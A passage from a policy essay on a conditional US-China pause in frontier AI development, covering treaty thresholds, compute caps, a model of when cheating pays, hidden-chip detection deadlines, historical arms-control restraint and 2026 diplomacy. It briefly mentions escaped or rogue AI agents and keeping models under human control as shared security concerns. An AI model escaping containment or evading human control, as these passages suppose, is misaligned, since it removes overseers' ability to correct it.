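Waiting is also dangerous, because everyone keeps building until the last necessary government signs. If unrestricted development carried a 1% chance of disaster each month, three years of negotiation would carry a 30% chance. Fudan University's analysis predicts that frontier AI would go through several generations before governments could agree on a pause, so an agreement written for one generation might not suit the models that existed when it took effect.

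### How many have to sign

Environmental treaties have for decades used minimum-participation clauses, which keep a treaty from binding anyone until enough countries have ratified it. The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) how such a clause can turn joining into a coordination problem, in which each country is willing to join if enough others do.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed 11 ratifications from parties that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, and it took effect at the start of 1989. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify it, the remaining countries couldn't reach 55% without Russia, and the treaty took effect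 only in 2005. A high threshold protects the countries that join early, but it gives a lot of bargaining power to any country whose ratification the others need.

A treaty on AI could use shares of computing power in the same way, but Kyoto's 55% threshold would fail. About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, so the United States could bring the treaty into force by ratifying it alone, which the clause should prevent. Only a threshold above 90% would guarantee that China had joined. The United States and China together have 82%, so other countries with nearly half of the remaining 18% would also have to ratify.

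A conditional pause is simpler if it names the countries that must join. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty that they think would need both the United States and China to be effective. The campaign group PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign its treaty, because it doesn't expect countries to give up a competitive advantage for long while others carry on. If the pause had to wait for all 193 signatures, and each government were independently 99% likely to sign, it would have only a 14% chance of starting. Most of those countries have no frontier developer, so the pause could start without them and they could join later.

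The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that grows to include nearly every state. They think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They expect the next closest country to catch up within a couple of years if the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere. The two countries could therefore start a pause by themselves, but they probably couldn't sustain it for the decades that MIRI has in mind.

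### What sets it off, and what it stops

Scholefield and colleagues' "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" makes a pause depend on danger rather than on what rivals do. Government institutes would test every model above a compute threshold, and if they found an unacceptable risk, the country concerned would have to make the developer pause. Otherwise, development could continue under supervision. This is easier to accept than a general pause because a government gives up nothing until the institutes find a problem.

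It also depends on the institutes reporting honestly. Each institute may be able to test only models developed in its own country, so the United States and China would each have to trust the other's institute to report when one of its own country's models is too dangerous. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. The tests are also better at finding some dangers than at showing that a model is safe, so a treaty that stops development only when a test finds a danger could let a dangerous model through.

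MIRI's draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations without requiring such a finding, which would stop the training of frontier models. American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, according to MIRI's *Summary*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules and technical controls to prevent training beyond a critical threshold.

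A cap on compute doesn't stop progress by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, after a little over four years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would match what a run of 10²⁶ achieves at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. That closes the gap but makes the agreement harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips in a building, while a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new algorithm almost anywhere.

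### When cheating pays

A pause is stable if a country that cheats gains less before the others find out than they can take back afterwards. Suppose each month of secret development is worth g points to the cheat, and the others detect it after T months. They then end the pause. The cheat loses b points for each of the M months of mutual restraint that remained, and the others also impose a penalty worth F points, for example by cutting off its supply of chips. Cheating doesn't pay if

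gT < F + bM

In this example, the pause lasts 24 months. A country that cheats from the first day must hide its work, so it advances at half its usual speed and gains half a month of lead each month. A month of lead is worth 2 points, as before, so g is 1. We also assume that mutual restraint is worth 0.25 points a month and that the penalty is 2 points.

| | Detection after one month | Detection after nine months |
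|---|---|---|
| Gain before detection | 1 | 9 |
| Loss of the remaining restraint | 5.75 | 3.75 |
| Penalty | 2 | 2 |
| Total loss | 7.75 | 5.75 |
| Does cheating pay? | No | Yes |

The break-even point is about 6.4 months. Slower detection makes cheating more attractive, because the cheat gains more before being caught and has less of the pause left to lose.

Inspectors must also be likely to detect cheating. If they either caught a cheat after one month or never did, they would need at least a 78% chance of catching it, because an undetected cheat would gain 24 points over the whole pause. If AI systems did most of the research, so that a month of secret work gained 10 points rather than 1, inspectors would have to catch the cheat within about 24 days.

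The more chips a cheat can hide, the less time inspectors have to find them. Scher and colleagues set a limit of 10²⁴ operations, calculate how quickly groups of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 would reach it at full speed, and set deadlines for finding the chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same chips a hundred times as long.

| Hidden chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Deadline for finding groups of this size |
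|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 |

The more chips a cheat uses, the faster the run but the easier it is to find, because the buildings, power lines and heat show up in satellite images. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ operations in one month would take about 38,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide. Finishing it in nine months would take only about 4,300, at a cost of roughly $130 million. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a determined government would not find it difficult to obtain 4,300.

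The condition has two weaknesses that faster detection can't fix. First, some gains can't be reversed. If the secret project produced a system that could defeat every response, the size of the penalty would no longer matter, and the others would have to stop the project before it succeeded. Second, a pause is fragile in its last months if the only penalty for cheating is that the pause ends. With detection after one month and F at zero, a side gains by cheating in roughly the last five months, because it has so little of the others' restraint left to lose. Each side can foresee this and may start preparing early. A penalty that continues after the pause ends would reduce the temptation.

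False alarms can also end a pause. If there were a 2% chance each month that one side wrongly accused the other of cheating and withdrew, a two-year pause would have a 38% chance of collapsing even if nobody cheated.

### What happens after a breach

MIRI's draft therefore has a procedure for handling suspected violations. An accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the agreement's Executive Council calls for an inspection, the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. These deadlines are short by arms control standards, which suits a stability condition measured in months.

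But the council decides by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The formal inspections would therefore be least reliable for the two countries that matter most, though each could still use its satellites, spies and informants, and could treat a refusal as evidence of guilt.

If a country broke the rules, the other members would usually start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. All members would promise in advance not to retaliate against measured action of this kind. It is hard to imagine either China or the United States keeping that promise after a strike on its own soil.

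A technical penalty might be more credible. Scher and colleagues mention that American and Chinese officials could install mutual "killswitches" in large groups of chips, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's chips. This would make F large without an attack. Each country would also have to let its main rival control a switch on some of its most valuable equipment, and trust that nobody else could operate it.

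*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that governments won't have such controls. A great power that broke an agreement would then mainly suffer damage to its reputation. If that damage is small, the agreement will hold only if violations are detected very quickly or both sides value mutual restraint highly.

### How the pause ends

A government is more likely to sign an agreement if it knows how it can leave. Finke examined the exit rules of eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, and found that none gives specific criteria for deciding that the treaty has done its job and can end. The rules mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early.

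An AI pause needs both an end date and a condition for lifting it. A fixed date is easy to verify but may arrive before AI is any safer, and developers can spend the time preparing to race again. A requirement that safety research has made enough progress fits the purpose better, but governments may disagree about whether researchers have met it. An accident count is easy to manipulate, even though it sounds more objective, because a group that wanted the pause to continue could cause accidents deliberately. A good record with restricted systems is also weak evidence that stronger ones would be safe.

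As a compromise, Finke proposes that the limit last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier, with four months' notice, after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to compete, the members would have time to respond before its data centre was ready.

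MIRI's draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. A country that leaves must hand over its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable, and it remains subject to attack if it then tries to build superintelligence. These terms protect the remaining members much better than Finke's rule, which requires four months' notice. But they leave a government with almost no real right to withdraw, which may stop it from signing. Finke's version is easier to join, but it is also easier to abandon, and a country could prepare in secret before giving notice.

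### Who would act before others join

Few of these plans ask a country to pause first. The signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but the letter doesn't ask for a pause. Fortune (2026) reports that they believe the world doesn't yet have those tools. Their approach fits the problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes, in which no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. The letter had 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier companies when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and nearly 1,400 by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer.

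Amodei's September plan has three steps, though he doesn't insist on a strict order. First, each company admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has already done on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

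Only the last step resembles a conditional pause with China. The agreement among democracies would be a pace limit that started without China, so it could reduce the American lead. It would still solve the problem among American companies, and Amodei thinks even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He needs the government's help because competing companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Leicht notes that some people think the president could use that law to stop them.

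The order of the steps makes sense under the stability condition. Evaluators already working inside American laboratories could later show Chinese officials that those laboratories had really slowed down. They would shorten the detection time on the American side before any agreement existed, but would shorten it on the Chinese side only if Beijing admitted evaluators too.

| Proposal | What starts the pause | Whose participation it needs | What happens before others join |
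|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's treaty | An international treaty | All UN members | No long pause by one country alone |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A finding of unacceptable risk | At least the United States and China | Audits and reporting rules, but no pause |
| Scher and colleagues | An international agreement | The United States and China, then nearly every state | Chip tracking and research on verification |
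| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | The US government and foreign partners | Work on tools for a later slowdown |
| Amodei's three steps | No single trigger | One company, then democracies, then the world | Evaluators, then a limit among democracies |

Some campaigners for a global pause also want individual countries to stop immediately. They argue that countries behind the leader would have less new research to copy, and that the danger is already too great to wait. This case for acting alone depends on how much China borrows from the United States.

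### Second place

A joint freeze would disadvantage the country that is behind, because if both countries stopped today, the United States would keep its lead. Fudan University's analysis quotes an industry analyst, Holger Mueller, who similarly wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition in its own favour.

Chinese officials also have historical reasons for suspicion. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American recalls reminding someone in Beijing that Washington and Moscow needed more than ten years after the Cuban missile crisis to work out how to cooperate on nuclear weapons. The person replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". One conversation doesn't establish Beijing's position, but it shows how a rival could see an offer of mutual restraint as a plan to manage its decline.

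A common ceiling would be fairer to China than a freeze. If the United States stopped at its present level and China could continue up to that level, China would catch up in about six months. Americans who value the lead would then have reason to complain. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, but they think preventing superintelligence is worth it.

Because China would resist permanent second place, the law professor Peter Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein would have the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development unless it joined a mutual slowdown. Suppose, for example, that Beijing values racing at 6 points, a pause that leaves it second at 4, and a pause on equal terms at 8. It would refuse the unequal pause and accept the equal one. If American pressure reduced the value of racing to 3, Beijing would accept either.

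The example also shows the limits of pressure. Washington has to convince Beijing that it will apply the pressure if China refuses and lift it if China agrees. If Chinese leaders expect the restrictions to stay whatever they do, they gain nothing by pausing. They may also refuse because giving in to a threat would make them look weak, even if the offer is better for China on paper.

### Chips as something to trade

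Chip exports are the most obvious American bargaining tool, but the Trump administration has used them for other purposes. In August 2025 it allowed Nvidia and AMD to resume selling some AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). In December it approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found no sign that Trump had obtained anything from China in exchange. By allowing these sales, Washington gave up some of what it might have offered China for a limit on AI.

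The trade truce of October 2025 is a better example of an exchange. The United States suspended a rule that extended export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China paused its restrictions on rare earth exports, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025). Each government gave something up because the other did, and each could restore its restriction if the deal failed. The truce is weak evidence that an AI pause would hold, because a secret training run would be harder to notice than a halt in rare earth shipments, which companies would notice quickly.

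Selling chips to China as a reward for joining a pause would leave less room to penalize China later and might give it the hardware to cheat. Rented computing power, which the United States could cut off at once, would be a safer reward. But China might see this as another form of dependence, particularly if it also wanted to build up its own chip industry.

### Clubs and deterrence

Countries could also make it expensive to stay outside an agreement. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries with a common climate policy put a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. In his model, agreements without penalties achieved very little, while small tariffs could hold together a large group of countries making deep emissions cuts. The Montreal Protocol also used trade restrictions, and Barrett gives them much of the credit for its wide membership.

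With a uniform tariff, customs officers wouldn't have to work out which AI system had helped design a car, as they would under the certification plan of Trager and colleagues. But the tariff has to be large compared with what a country gains by staying out. A 3% tariff on $500 billion of exports would cost at most about $15 billion a year. That could persuade a country with no frontier developer to join, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that expects the lead in AI to decide the balance of power. A club is therefore more useful for recruiting other countries after the United States and China have agreed than for getting those two to agree.

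Deterrence doesn't require an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) describe what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert interference and moving on to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres if necessary. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to stop it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in roughly this position.

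Under the stability condition, sabotage can remove the gain as well as add a penalty. It would be most useful against a project that no sanction could reverse once it succeeded. But rivals have to discover the project in time and roughly agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. A new data centre could serve ordinary customers or train a superintelligence, and improvements in software might leave no visible sign.

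Sabotage could lead to war. A government might mistake a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a wider attack, or feel that it had to answer a strike on its territory. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states can reduce misunderstandings by agreeing on the steps of escalation beforehand, and reduce casualties by building data centres away from cities. Scher and colleagues add that clear rules about force make deterrence stronger and abuse less likely. These precautions are reasonable, but they don't make it safe for one nuclear power to bomb another's data centres. The threat also won't deter if neither side believes the other would carry it out.

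Economic pressure can escalate too. Beijing could answer a new limit on chips with another limit on rare earths, and both countries might end up poorer and less willing to negotiate. Escalation is less likely if Washington threatens a small first step and offers a clear way to end the pressure than if it starts by threatening everything it could do.

### Conditions as an excuse

A government that never intends to pause can safely promise to pause if everyone else does. A rival can make the same promise, and each can blame the other while both keep racing. Fudan University's analysis raises similar doubts about Anthropic's sincerity, because the company was vague about its willingness to join the pause it had proposed and released two new frontier models five days after the proposal.

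Anthropic's releases don't prove that it was insincere, because a company that would stop only if its competitors stopped would have made them too. But since a sincere company and an insincere one would act the same way until competitors agreed to stop, the promise is poor evidence of what Anthropic would do if they did. The same is true of such promises by governments.

A government can make a promise to pause more credible by putting it into law. Congress could pass a law that would start a pause automatically once China had enacted a matching rule and admitted inspectors. A later Congress could repeal the law, but would have to do so openly, and until then China could start the pause by meeting those conditions. China could pass a similar law. Each law would need to define a matching rule precisely, or either government could always find some difference that let it refuse to pause.

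Governments can also pay for the preparations now. In the early stages of MIRI's plan, the United States and China would track chips, open secure lines of communication and tell each other about very large training runs before they began. A government that did not intend to pause would have less reason to accept the expense and loss of secrecy. Preparation can also become an excuse if it goes on for years, so it needs deadlines. For example, each country might have to show by a fixed date that it could find a hidden group of 4,300 chips within a month.

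## Whether rivals have answered restraint with restraint

A country needs to make its pause conditional only if its rivals would not slow down otherwise, and the argument for waiting assumes that they wouldn't. There is little evidence on this from AI so far. But governments have limited other dangerous technologies without waiting for a treaty, and some of their rivals then did the same.

### Stopping nuclear tests

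On March 31, 1958, just after finishing a large series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. Both countries went ahead with the tests they had planned, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year from October 31, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union did the same. After two more Soviet tests in early November, all three countries stopped.

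No treaty bound the countries observing the nuclear testing moratorium. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it set off a bomb on September 1. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

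The nuclear test moratorium had lasted 34 months, even though nobody could inspect compliance. But a test series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while their diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. President John F. Kennedy said in March 1962 that Americans now knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and on August 5 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

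This offer didn't need inspectors, because atmospheric tests spread fallout that other countries can detect. Talks on a complete ban had stalled over how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept to check for underground tests, so the treaty still allowed those tests. Kennedy also gave up little. The United States had finished a big atmospheric series the previous autumn, and it carried out about two-thirds of its nuclear tests after the treaty, nearly all of them underground. The treaty made testing cleaner but did little to slow weapons development. China refused to sign and exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964.

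The Soviet Union, under Mikhail Gorbachev, again stopped all nuclear testing on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. The Reagan administration said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones. It also doubted that it could detect small Soviet explosions, and pointed out that Moscow had just finished a busy round of testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing on February 26, 1987, after almost 19 months.

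During the moratorium, Gorbachev did let American scientists working with a private environmental group install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the claim that nobody could check a ban. He stopped testing again in October 1991, and within a year Congress had passed an American moratorium. His offer was nearly the same both times, but the American response changed because the Cold War was over by then and Washington had much less use for new warheads.

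### Germ weapons, warheads and spray cans

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germ weapons were too unpredictable to be much use to its army. Some advisers also thought it unwise to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass killing. The decision would have made sense even if no other country had copied it.

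More than a hundred countries eventually followed the United States in renouncing biological weapons, at least on paper. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, with no provision for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had thought President Nixon's announcement of the American renunciation was a trick, although the renunciation was real.

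Moscow responded far more quickly to the American nuclear withdrawals of 1991. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two announcements covered many thousands of warheads, without a treaty or inspections.

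Both leaders had an urgent reason to act because the Soviet Union had just survived a coup and was breaking up, and nobody knew who would control the warheads scattered across its republics. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, but it did withdraw those warheads to its own territory.

The American ban on most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol later restricted, took much longer to have an effect abroad. Sprays had accounted for roughly half of American CFC use when scientists first warned about the chemicals, but manufacturers had cheap substitutes by the time the ban took effect in 1978. Canada and some Nordic countries took similar steps. The European Community, whose producers competed with American ones, agreed only to freeze its production capacity and modestly cut aerosol use. World production fell for a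 few years and then rose again as other uses grew.

The Montreal Protocol came nine years after the ban. In the meantime, scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and DuPont, the largest American producer, came out in favour of international limits. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recounts in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that American companies feared further domestic rules that their foreign competitors would escape. The ban therefore helped more by giving American companies a reason to want a treaty than by setting an example.

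### Osgood's small steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for a country to act first without taking a large risk. In his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, he called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A government announces a series of small conciliatory steps and carries them out on schedule. It invites the rival to reciprocate but takes each step whether or not the rival does. The rival must be able to verify each step, and no step may weaken the country's ability to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps are larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government answers firmly and then returns to small steps.

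The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that the events of 1963 were a real trial of such a strategy. Within weeks of Kennedy's speech, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and the Soviets stopped jamming American broadcasts. Sales of American wheat followed later. In laboratory games that the psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed in 1978, players cooperated more with an opponent who announced cooperative moves and then made them. But a government that trusts the wrong rival risks far more than these players did, since it may lose a war rather than a little money.

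Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium on nuclear testing shows that following Osgood's advice isn't enough. He announced it in advance, kept to it for months without a response and repeatedly invited Washington to join. It failed because Washington wanted to keep testing. It was also a larger step than Osgood advised, since the Soviet Union stopped all testing at once.

To apply GRIT to a pace limit on AI, Washington might stop American frontier research for one week and invite China to match it. Each time China did, the next stop would be twice as long. After stops of one, two, four and eight weeks, both countries would have paused for 15 weeks, without either risking more than eight weeks at a time. If China ignored the first stop, Washington might try two more one-week stops and then give up, having lost three weeks of a six-month lead. At 2 points for each month of lead, as in the earlier accounting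 example, that loss is about 1.4 points, compared with 12 for an unanswered six-month pause.

A government could therefore learn how its rival would respond while giving up far less than a full pause would require. However, the first steps may be too short for the rival to notice. Foreign scientists could detect an atmospheric nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but they would struggle to tell whether a laboratory in Beijing had stopped its research for a week. The steps would have to be more visible, such as switching off a large data centre while inspectors watched, and that would require an agreement first.

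### What the answered steps had in common

| Step | What the first country gave up | How its rival responded | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests | Stopped too, then resumed after 34 months | Pace limit |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Weapons it had little use for | Signed a treaty and secretly broke it | A ban with the cost of a floor |
| CFC sprays, 1978 | One use of the chemicals | Europe made a modest cut, then signed a treaty in 1987 | Safety floor |
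| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | All nuclear tests | Kept testing | Pace limit |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Tests in the open air | Signed a treaty within eight weeks | Safety floor |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Short-range weapons abroad and at sea | Made similar cuts within eight days | Safety floor |

The comparison with AI is loose, but the two attempts to stop all nuclear tests are closest to a pace limit, because a country that can't test has trouble developing better bombs. One attempt collapsed, and the United States never joined the other. The measures closest to safety floors did better. The halt to atmospheric tests protected people from fallout, and the withdrawals of 1991 made it less likely that somebody would steal a warhead or fire one without permission.

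Six famous cases can't show how often restraint is returned. Historians remember them partly because they were dramatic, and dozens of small gestures that got no response have probably been forgotten. It is also hard to know how much the first step mattered. Gorbachev had his own reasons to collect his warheads in 1991, and he might have done so even if Bush had said nothing.

With those limits in mind, the cases show that rivals sometimes follow. They seem to do so when they already have a reason to want the restriction and can keep most of what they value. The first step then helps mainly by reassuring the rival that it won't be restraining itself alone, as in an assurance game. Washington's behaviour in 1985 looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because reassurance made no difference.

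Being able to check compliance mattered most where one side was tempted to cheat. The 1991 nuclear withdrawals went fairly well without inspections because both sides wanted the warheads under control. The germ weapons treaty also lacked inspections, but the Soviet military wanted the weapons and had good reason to think it could hide them.

The timing of a pause can also make rivals suspicious. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958 and again in 1985, each time just after finishing a round of tests. American officials concluded both times that it was offering to give up something it didn't currently need. An American developer that pauses just after training its best model invites the same suspicion in Beijing.

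If the Chinese government believes that AI will decide the balance of power, it would find a pace limit harder to match than any of these restrictions, because it would be giving up something that it badly wants and that outsiders can barely observe. The history is more encouraging about rules that keep models inside their test environments or out of terrorists' hands.

### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

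Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. At the first meeting, their delegations discussed a protocol of best practices for keeping the strongest models away from criminals and terrorists, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that Beijing wanted to talk about guardrails because of that lead.

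If he is right, slowing down first would remove the main reason China has to negotiate. On September 8 he dismissed a pause because China wouldn't join one. The Center for American Progress notes that the remark leaves some hope, since evidence of Chinese cooperation could in principle change his mind.

By then, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, had set out two principles for the talks: Washington should apply any rules to American companies first, and both sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition. That distinction would be useful, but it also suits China. Beijing could classify an escaped AI agent as a security threat and American chip controls as competition, then ask Washington to discuss only the first and drop the second.

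Amodei's September essay called for the industry to slow down and asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

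This reaction is weak evidence that China would reject restraint. Amodei led a company, not a government, and he proposed that American companies slow down voluntarily while Chinese companies were forced to. A Chinese official could reasonably have seen the proposal as an attack. Osgood would have advised against announcing a concession and a threat together.

Diplomacy continued anyway. On September 20, after talks with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The Associated Press report on the proposal (Sedensky, 2026) adds that Trump was resisting calls to slow AI development because he thought doing so would help China catch up. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part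 of these trade talks (Global Times, 2026).

Trump seemed to want very little from the summit that followed. On the morning of September 24, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

The governments nevertheless agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both official versions, which nearly match, though the White House said the next exchange would take place by November and the Chinese version said in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using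 the channel or what a warning would contain.

China's foreign ministry then confirmed that it wanted to keep talking but insisted that the United Nations remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But by October 2 Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety while announcing a voluntary accord with six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

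### What the dialogue has produced

The channel and the dialogue survived that rejection. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the talks would cover two ordinary safety floors, how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep people in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the governments had not announced a date, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. China's public summary did not list the topics Bessent had named.

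It is unclear whether the dialogue met before the end of the month. The public results came from the leaders, who talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had used similar words earlier in the year when he launched China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so this was an established position.

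Trump said he and China's leader had agreed that AI should have at least minimum guardrails but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulations that tried to control or suppress the technology, which is compatible with the agreement if the minimum is low enough.

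Bessent described a more definite agreement between the leaders, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is much broader, but neither country can easily inspect the other's command systems to check whether a person is really deciding.

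Everything the governments have agreed to so far is closer to a safety floor than to a pace limit. Each government has its own reasons to want a warning about a runaway agent or to keep its weapons under human command, and neither has to slow its research. The historical cases suggest that agreements of this kind are the most likely to survive.

Washington has not tried a slowdown, so the record does not show that China would refuse to match one. American companies have delayed some training runs, but three days before the Shenzhen meeting their government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. It would be hard for China to recognise this mixture of voluntary caution and deliberate pressure as an offer of mutual restraint.

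Chinese companies have shown some restraint. Moonshot released its model with reduced hacking skills in October, weeks after American companies had called for more caution. But Moonshot's reason was that an open-weight model can't be recalled, which would have applied whatever the Americans did, so its restraint may not have been a response to theirs.

### Would Beijing cheat?

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, takes the pessimistic view that Beijing seeks agreements in order to cheat on them. On this view, China's interest in AI talks is a warning sign, because an agreement would restrain American companies, which answer to courts and journalists, while Chinese laboratories carried on in secret.

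The cyber agreement of September 2015 gives this view some support. Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a large fall in Chinese attacks, but the fall had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By late 2018 a senior official of the National Security Agency had said publicly that China was well outside the limits it had agreed to. The agreement did little to change Chinese behaviour permanently, and it was fairly hard to tell when the violations started.

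The Center for American Progress thinks self-interest could make China a partner even without trust. The Communist Party's first concern is staying in power, which a rogue AI could threaten by causing chaos across the country. The party probably believes it controls its own laboratories, so it would worry more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model under pressure from competitors and investors, and would want to know what Washington was doing to prevent that. This is an inference about the party's interests rather than evidence of its plans, but it fits Xi's repeated remarks about human control.

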